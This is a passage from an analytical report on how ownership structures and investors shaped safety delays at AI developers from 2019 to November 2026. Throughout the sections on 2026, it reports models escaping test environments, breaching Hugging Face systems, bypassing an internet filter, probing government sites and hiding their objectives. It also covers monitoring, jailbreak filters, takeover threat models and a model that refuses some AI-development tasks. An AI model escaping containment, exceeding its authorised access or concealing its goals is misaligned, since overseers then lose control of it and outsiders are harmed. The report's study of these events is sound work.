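Morley and colleagues defend Anthropic's design partly by arguing that safety and profit conflict less than critics assume. They report that the founders believe the two go together and that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If the founders are right, the guardians will rarely cost investors much. But this belief also gives the guardians a reason to approve a risky release, because falling behind would weaken the company's influence over safety. The trust is needed most when safety and profit do conflict. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic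 warns investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with the company's long-term financial interests.

Morley and colleagues also defend investors' right to overrule the trustees. They call the trust a "modest experiment" and think a novel arrangement needs some protection against trustees who act badly. Investors might also have refused to put money into Anthropic without this right. The plan was for the required supermajority to rise as the technology became more powerful, so that investors would find it harder to interfere when the stakes were higher. This compromise is reasonable in principle, but its value depended on percentages that Anthropic kept private.

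### Danish foundations

Denmark has a much longer record of companies controlled by nonprofits. Foundations there control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has no owners, and its board usually has to keep the company going and give some of the profits to good causes.

Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies changed managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and had more stable ownership, all signs of patience. Their lower debt may also help with safety, since heavily indebted companies in other industries had more product recalls. But founders may choose to put companies that are already solid and cautious into foundations, so foundation ownership may not have caused all of the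 difference.

Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that listed Danish companies under foundation control performed at least as well as other listed companies. This suggests a company can do well without an owner who gets rich from it. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen later found that foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers, for example by sharing fewer members with them. If the same applies to AI developers, the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a weakness.

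The Danish foundations have rarely had to choose between their mission and profit as an AI guardian might. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's equity and 77% of its votes. It has to provide a stable basis for the company's business, and it supports science and humanitarian work, largely with money from the company. Higher profits therefore serve both purposes. Fried and Reiter make the same point about the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey and supports a school for disadvantaged children. Neither body exists to protect the public from the company's products.

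Novo Nordisk's foundation also shows that a long-term owner can push a company to move faster. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation pushed for a faster change of course than the board wanted. The chair and all the other independent directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. No other investor could have stopped this. An AI foundation with the same power could replace directors it considered too slow to release a model.

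The OpenAI Foundation also plans to fund its charitable work from its stake in the company, but unlike the Danish foundation, it has a mission that may require the company to give up profit. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict, but it has no money of its own to draw on in a dispute with the company.

### The trustees and Mythos

According to a news report, Anthropic's trustees encouraged the company to limit the April 2026 release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. This is the closest thing to a public example of the trustees influencing a safety delay. The Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan lists the limited release among Anthropic's safety measures but does not mention the trustees' role.

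Encouragement would fit the trustees' formal role, since Anthropic describes them as advising the board and the company's leaders as well as selecting directors. But it is much weaker evidence than an order would be, because Anthropic's managers may already have intended to limit the release, with the trustees only agreeing. Alternatively, the advice may have settled an argument among the managers, or given them confidence that most of the board would support them if investors complained about the lost revenue. Distinguishing these possibilities would require knowing what the managers planned before they heard from the trustees.

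## Safety delays at unlisted developers: OpenAI, and Anthropic before November 2026

OpenAI has never listed its shares, and Anthropic did not list its own until 19 November 2026. But both have had outside investors for years and spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. Their decisions show how developers behave when they have investors to satisfy but no daily share price.

### Early delays, 2019 to 2024

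In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little revenue, since it had nothing to sell. OpenAI was also still purely a nonprofit when it decided to withhold the full model, and announced its profit-making arm in March 2019.

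Anthropic may have given up much more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up a race between developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic lost the chance to be first, though nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT.

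OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and refinement. Some of that work made the model more accurate as well as safer, so the delay was partly about quality. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tried out an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The early trial is a rare sign of an investor being less patient than the developer.

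OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, for much less time than GPT-4. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had felt pressure to finish the main safety tests in about a week, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were done. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4, which could justify some of the difference. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman had also left between the two releases, but OpenAI was unlisted throughout.

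### The open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a new model, which would let anyone copy and run it. Altman postponed the release twice. In June he said the researchers had discovered something worth waiting for, so the first delay was for quality rather than safety. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed the release again to allow more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them.

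OpenAI released the model on 5 August, so the second delay lasted around three weeks. OpenAI's researchers had trained a version to be good at biology and hacking, to see how dangerous somebody else could make the model. They concluded that this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

The safety explanation is believable, but OpenAI may also have wanted time to compare its model with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on the day Altman announced the delay. The delay cost OpenAI's owners very little, since the company was going to give the model away.

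### Anthropic weakens its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

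Such a promise is useful because a company makes it before anyone knows what the company will have to give up to keep it. An executive who later wants to go ahead has to break the promise in public, and investors who object to a pause will already have been warned that one was possible.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. According to Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

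Anthropic's argument is stronger for releasing a model than for a risky training run. If a rival is about to sell a model that helps hackers just as much, holding back Anthropic's model prevents few attacks. But if Anthropic's own model might escape during training, pausing the training removes that danger whatever the rival does.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause commitment with regular risk reports, outside reviews and a published safety roadmap. In an appendix on commitments related to competitors, Anthropic makes a narrower promise to delay development and deployment in some circumstances if it believes it has a significant lead. The promise therefore doesn't cover a close race, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

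It is hard to tell whether investors influenced the change. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) notes that the change came as Anthropic secured $30 billion in new funding. Owners who cared only about profit would have welcomed it, but so would owners who cared about the public and believed Anthropic's argument. The previous version of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees probably had a chance to object, but no public objection from them is on record.

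OpenAI had already loosened its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The revised version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. The old promise to pause therefore no longer applied when its staff started using Mythos, though the shared date doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy for the sake of the model.

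Anthropic announced the model as Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It said the model was too good at hacking for general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public waited about 9 weeks from the announcement and 15 weeks from the start of internal use.

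Judged by what ended it, this was a safety delay, since Anthropic already had a model that customers wanted and released a similar one when the filters were ready. It held back the less restricted version for longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was still available only to approved partners.

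Anthropic had warned that, even with the filters, it probably couldn't prevent every general-purpose jailbreak, a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's models hyped as scarily powerful apparently scared the government too much*. An order from the US government then forced the company to disable the models. Anthropic didn't choose this interruption, so the time customers lost isn't evidence about its owners.

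Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much the restriction cost. It gave up sales of the model to most customers for several months, but the selected organisations gained experience with it, which may have made some of them loyal customers. No investor seems to have complained publicly, and the trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release.

One of Fable's safeguards may also have helped the owners. The model refuses some tasks that would help develop other advanced AI models. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up AI development, but critics suspect it also wants to stop competitors from learning from its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

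Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos much sooner than the public did. Before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of whether it behaved as intended. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

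### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI paused staff access to a model it had trained to work on long tasks after the model failed, in limited internal use, in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

A more serious incident also came to light in July. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed work to resume case by case. On 7 August it decided that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

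On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller runs, and gave no date for the largest one. The pause did not cover customer-facing products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

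OpenAI said that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring system would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work cost $1 billion a year, monitoring would add $200 million. OpenAI doesn't plan to charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so its owners will bear the cost for as long as the monitoring continues, and over several years it could easily exceed the cost of a two-week pause.

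In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised more than a pause of this kind. At the Critical level, it was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) explains. OpenAI stopped a large part of its work on Astra but continued the training and testing that met its new security rules. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether those rules were strict enough, which OpenAI itself judged. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

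OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had already launched the model by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rivals. The public therefore got OpenAI's first Critical model within five weeks of the company's first warning about it. Demand was so high that OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 plan to save computing power for existing subscribers.

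Altman explained the August pause publicly, but OpenAI didn't say who had made the decision. Since September 2024, a committee of its board has had the authority to delay launches over safety, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the committee took part. No investors were reported to have asked for the pause or opposed it.

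### Anthropic's quieter pause

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it too had paused some training after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It stopped outside groups from running hacking tests on unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own hacking tests. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some had still not resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

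Part of this pause was probably already under way when Anthropic said it didn't need one. Both statements can be true, since stopping some kinds of training is different from stopping work on a model. But anyone comparing the companies in mid-August would have thought only OpenAI had slowed down.

Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). This may have cost the company more than the pause did, because those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell.

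### OpenAI's halt in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's argument that training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

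OpenAI announced the wider halt hours after disclosing that its agents had also acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites that summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The government hadn't ordered the halt. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The halt ended on 1 October, after 11 days. It is one of the clearer safety delays because OpenAI had said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The company moved training into an environment with no live internet access and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that these models had found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks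 that were meant to be separate.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The pause probably did hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but they gave no figure and had a reason to emphasise the harm, because their essay argued for shared rules that would bind their rivals too.

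### Keeping a model from the public only

The delays affected very different parts of the business.

| When | What the developer held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | Full version of GPT-2 | Release of smaller versions |
| 2022 to March 2023 | Claude | Internal safety research |
| July to August 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | OpenAI's paid products |
| April to June 2026 | General access to a Mythos-class model | Internal use and access for selected organisations |
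| Summer 2026, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | Customer products and some other training |
| Summer 2026, several weeks | Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Other training |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Work on less capable models |

Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos while its staff used the model. In August and September, OpenAI instead stopped research but kept serving customers.

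*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on a blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the approach Anthropic took with Mythos may not reduce risk. The argument is mainly about a future AI that could seize power for itself or for a few people. A company would use each generation of AI to build the next, so the dangerous generation's goals would depend on the models used internally before it. By the time anyone considered releasing the dangerous model to the public, it might be able to hide its intentions or escape, so careful testing before release could come too late.

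On this view, keeping models from the public also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't study them or use them for safety research, governments and voters don't find out how quickly the technology is improving, and only a small number of people can use the most powerful systems. AI Futures Notes therefore recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It says it would have been better for Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training it.

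The post describes its conclusion as tentative and acknowledges three objections. Public access makes it easier for criminals to use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the post accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term. Release also lets rival developers use the model in their own research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback. Finally, a company that gets used to delaying releases may become more willing to delay earlier steps.

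Suppose that keeping a model private lowers the risk of a disaster through misuse by 0.3 percentage points a month. The delay makes people safer if the secrecy raises the risk of a disaster inside the company by 0.1 points a month, but less safe if it raises that risk by 0.4 points. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect, and both probably differ between a model that is good at hacking and one that can do most AI research by itself.

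Events in 2026 support part of the argument. The Hugging Face breach and the escape of 20 September both involved models that no customer could use, so delaying their release would not have prevented either. But these incidents don't show that releasing the models sooner would have made the companies' own use of them safer. The gap between internal and public models also continued. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report covered an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

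The argument also affects how much readers can infer about a developer's owners from a delay. Even impatient owners may tolerate a delay that affects only the public, but stopping training of the next model threatens the company's lead, which they may value more than a few months of sales. OpenAI's halt in September was much shorter than the restriction on Mythos, but each week of it may have been worse for the owners.

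### What private ownership explains

While they were unlisted, both companies delayed models at a cost, and both weakened their promises to delay. Private companies can clearly do either. Private ownership also can't explain why OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 and reportedly about a week on the main safety tests for GPT-4o.

The written promises are a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic dropped its broader commitment to pause in February and still paused some of its training that summer. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level, but it continued some work on Astra and launched it soon after confirming that the model had reached that level. A promise could still lead a company to pause when it would otherwise have gone ahead, but no such case is visible in this record.

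Most of the pauses in training followed an incident that outsiders could trace to the company, as the halts at Uber and Cruise did. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of business customers, so even owners who cared only about money could have supported these pauses. The restriction of Mythos and Anthropic's decision in 2022 are better evidence of concern for other people, because Anthropic acted before an accident forced it to. But Anthropic also had reason to fear being blamed if criminals used Mythos in a major attack.

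Apart from Microsoft's early test of GPT-4, there is little sign that owners pressed for speed, though they may have done so in private. Investors in an unlisted company can call the chief executive, and there is no public share price to indicate their views. Companies are also more likely to announce delays they made than delays they considered and rejected, so the record probably makes both developers look more cautious than they were.

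Both developers paused training in 2026 while they were reportedly preparing to list, although pressure for quick results should be strong at such a time. In September Altman accepted that putting more emphasis on safety would have drawbacks but said it was worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Few investors would want to buy shares in a company that had lost control of its models, so the coming offerings may have encouraged short pauses after a public incident while still discouraging longer ones. Anthropic announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks in training its next model, only after it had sold its shares.

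## Safety delays at listed developers, and how investors reacted

Shareholders in a listed company can sell within minutes of hearing about a delay, so if they dislike caution, the share price should visibly fall. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were listed years before the first modern chatbots. xAI joined them through SpaceX in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

### Alphabet waits, then hurries

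Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not open either to the general public. According to The Wall Street Journal, two researchers who had built the chatbot, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed to release it. Executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

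Google also had commercial reasons to wait, so even an owner who cared only about profit could have favoured the delay. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up. People expect a search company to get its facts right, and chatbots often made things up. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have drawn people away from the search pages where Google sells advertisements.

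Google ended the delay because ChatGPT succeeded, not because it had fixed LaMDA's faults. The New York Times reported that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together control Alphabet's votes, joined meetings about how to respond, and that Google created a faster review process for AI products. In this case, the founders' involvement increased as the company became less cautious.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7.7% on 8 February, a loss of roughly $100 billion. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, which would have given managers a reason to test more. But Microsoft had launched its own search chatbot on 7 February, and investors who feared that Google was falling behind would have wanted it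 to move faster. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks later. Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready.

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% the following Monday, although the problem was more embarrassing than dangerous. The feature stayed off for about six months.

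Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, labelling the first version experimental. It published the model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, 22 days later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul. The delay meant outsiders couldn't check the tests while people were already using the model, though it doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. Stein's model predicts that managers under pressure will neglect work such as testing that outsiders can't check. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, however, it published a separate report on severe risks.

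Alphabet was listed and controlled by the same two founders throughout these decisions, so its ownership can't explain why it held LaMDA back for more than a year and then prepared Bard in a few months.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, to people on a waiting list. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing before training it further. Within ten days of the launch, the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

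On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, because the chatbot behaved worst in long ones. The company began to relax the limit within days. In 2016 it had withdrawn another misbehaving chatbot, Tay, less than a day after launch. This time it kept the product running, perhaps because it had much more to gain. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

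Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so it is the most likely to face ordinary stock market pressure. The documented pressure, however, came from managers. The newsletter Platformer obtained a 2022 recording in which a vice-president told an ethics team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer badly wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Nadella may have been thinking of the share price, which rose by about 4% on the day of the Bing launch, but he may just have wanted to beat Google.

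Microsoft later delayed a Windows feature for clear safety reasons. In May 2024 it announced Recall, which regularly saves screenshots so that AI can search them. Security researchers showed that malicious software could easily read the saved data. Microsoft postponed the feature five days before its planned June launch, added encryption, made Recall optional and released it widely in April 2025. The delay probably cost little, since Microsoft could sell Windows without Recall.

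### Meta's releases under one controller

Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta's votes throughout its work on AI, and the company's release decisions have varied a great deal in that time. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta then loosened access, publishing the weights of Llama 2 that July for almost anybody to use.

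Meta held back two models for safety reasons that summer. It delayed one of the four sizes of Llama 2 because it hadn't had enough time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording, but kept it private because of the risk of misuse. Neither decision cost Meta much. It was giving Llama 2 away, and a larger version was already available.

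Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because of concerns about its quality. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify releasing it, and Meta's shares fell by more than 2% that day. Investors had good reason to be disappointed, because the delay suggested that Meta's research was going badly. A safety delay can suggest that research is going well if the company has a working model that customers want.

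A controlling founder can also push for fewer safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had urged staff to loosen restrictions on Meta's chatbots to make them more engaging. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards. Three months later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". His voting control allowed him to take either position, but it doesn't predict which one he would take.

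### xAI before and after the listing

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests. Only a day earlier, the version of Grok on Musk's social network X had praised Hitler, which xAI blamed on a change to its instructions. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing report. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch. It also published its final risk policy that month, having missed its own deadline in May.

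In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image tools after people had used them to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. By then regulators in several countries were investigating. Like Uber and Cruise with their self-driving cars, xAI acted after the harm was public.

xAI was unlisted at the time of both episodes, so they aren't evidence about the stock market. SpaceX's listing makes a before-and-after comparison possible, but there is little public evidence yet that xAI has become either more or less careful. There is also no strong reason to expect a change. Musk was in control both before the listing and after it. The main difference is that SpaceX must now tell investors about important risks, which could make a badly tested model more expensive if shareholders sue.

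### What Anthropic told investors before they bought

In September 2026, two months before its listing, Anthropic seemed to be under pressure both to slow down and to release new models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". Later that month, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three people who said the company was considering a new model launch to counter the momentum of OpenAI's Astra. This wasn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company can launch a finished model and still slow down the training of the next one. Still, one would expect a company about to sell shares to face pressure to respond to a rival.

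In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that safety measures may slow its models' progress compared with competitors' and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to make the model's weights harder to steal. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic didn't identify the model or say when the delay happened or whether the launch would be late, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) pointed out.

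Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages described risks to the business. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a large accident. It also warned that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure.

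Mowshowitz believed that Anthropic had still played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He thought it treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down by itself and that its central business plan was to use AI to build better AI. He said Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A company that believes this has a strong commercial reason not to delay internal use of its models.

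The number of warnings is weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave, because buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to include everything. But the warnings may make later delays easier. Someone who bought shares at $83 can't easily complain that they weren't warned, and investors who strongly objected could buy something else. The offering still raised $81 billion. Those who bought were probably more tolerant of safety delays than investors in general, so their reaction to a delay may not be a good guide to how shareholders in another company would respond.

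### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic had been listed for 11 days when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several restrictions at different stages of the company's work.

| Stage | What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Internal use | Full staff access to one frontier model | While it tested the model further and improved monitoring |
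| Internal use in AI research | Use of each new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities | First 14 days after training, as an experiment |
| General release | New frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Amodei said that Anthropic would use the training delay to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. The company was also moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

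*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. OpenAI's halts that summer and autumn, by contrast, followed escapes by its models. Anthropic was under public pressure, however. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

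Several reports confused the restrictions with one another. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's public release, but Amodei's six weeks applied to the start of training, and the pause in releases had no fixed end. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the restrictions did not affect models customers were already using.

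Anthropic may also have decided on the delay before it was listed, and only announced it afterwards. It had planned to start pretraining in November, and a company usually prepares such an expensive run well in advance. Ordinary shareholders couldn't have stopped the delay in either case, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders hold most of the voting power.

### One delay or two?

The delay in the prospectus and the one Amodei announced may be the same. Both affected the pretraining of a new frontier model, and both were meant to protect its weights. Their stated lengths, "more than a month" and six weeks, are also consistent. Anthropic could have decided by October to postpone a run planned for November. If so, it would have had good reason to tell investors, because American law requires a prospectus to include information that matters to buyers.

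There are also reasons to think the two delays were separate. EconoTimes and Radar Digital both describe the October disclosure in the past tense, as though the delay were already over, but Amodei's delay had weeks left. Both mention only theft as the reason, while Amodei also wanted time to improve alignment. Neither Lotz nor Nolan connects the November announcement with the earlier disclosure.

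The public evidence doesn't settle whether there was one delay or two. A single delay that later gained a second purpose seems slightly more likely, because Anthropic would probably have disclosed a decision this large before selling shares, and news reports of the prospectus mention only one delay. But the company may have made the November decision after it finished the prospectus.

If there was only one delay, investors had known about most of it for five weeks, and on 30 November they learned only the dates, the work on alignment, the possible extension and the other restrictions. If there were two, the second was new, but investors already knew that Anthropic was willing to postpone training for security reasons. In both cases, the share price probably already reflected some of the cost.

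### What the share price can show

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have been rewarding caution, though the price rise alone does not establish this.

Finance researchers test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's return after some news with the return it would normally have had. The difference is the abnormal return:

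abnormal return = R − (a + b·M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the whole market's return. Researchers estimate a and b, which describe how the share usually moves with the market, from perhaps 120 or more earlier trading days. They then compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily swings to see whether it could easily be chance.

Alphabet's fall after the Bard advertisement is a good example. The American market fell by about 1.1% that day. If a is zero and Alphabet usually moves 1.1 times as much as the market, its shares should have fallen by about 1.2%. They fell by 7.7%, so the abnormal return was about −6.5%. If the abnormal return normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points a day, this is more than four times the usual variation and almost certainly not chance. (The values for a, b and the usual variation are only illustrative.)

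The method can't be applied properly to Anthropic, because its shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, and those days were unusually volatile. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares began trading at about $111, 34% above the offer price of $83, and fell below $83 the following week. If such a share typically moves by 6% a day for reasons unrelated to safety, it would move by 7% or more, up or down, on about one day in four. A move of 15.9% would be rare, so something probably changed investors' minds that Monday, but it needn't have been the training delay.

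One possible reason investors bought shares is that they believed rumours about encryption. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat it, though some experts thought the claims exaggerated. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* reports that on 1 December Anthropic said it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, though with no practical consequences for today's security systems. Investors who believed the rumours may have concluded that Anthropic's unreleased models were stronger than they had realised.

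Amodei's essay also contained several pieces of news. It proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals as well, and investors might have liked the proposal more than the delay. They could also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt comfortably ahead. Or they could have welcomed better protection for the weights, a precaution that mostly protects shareholders because the weights are among the company's most valuable property.

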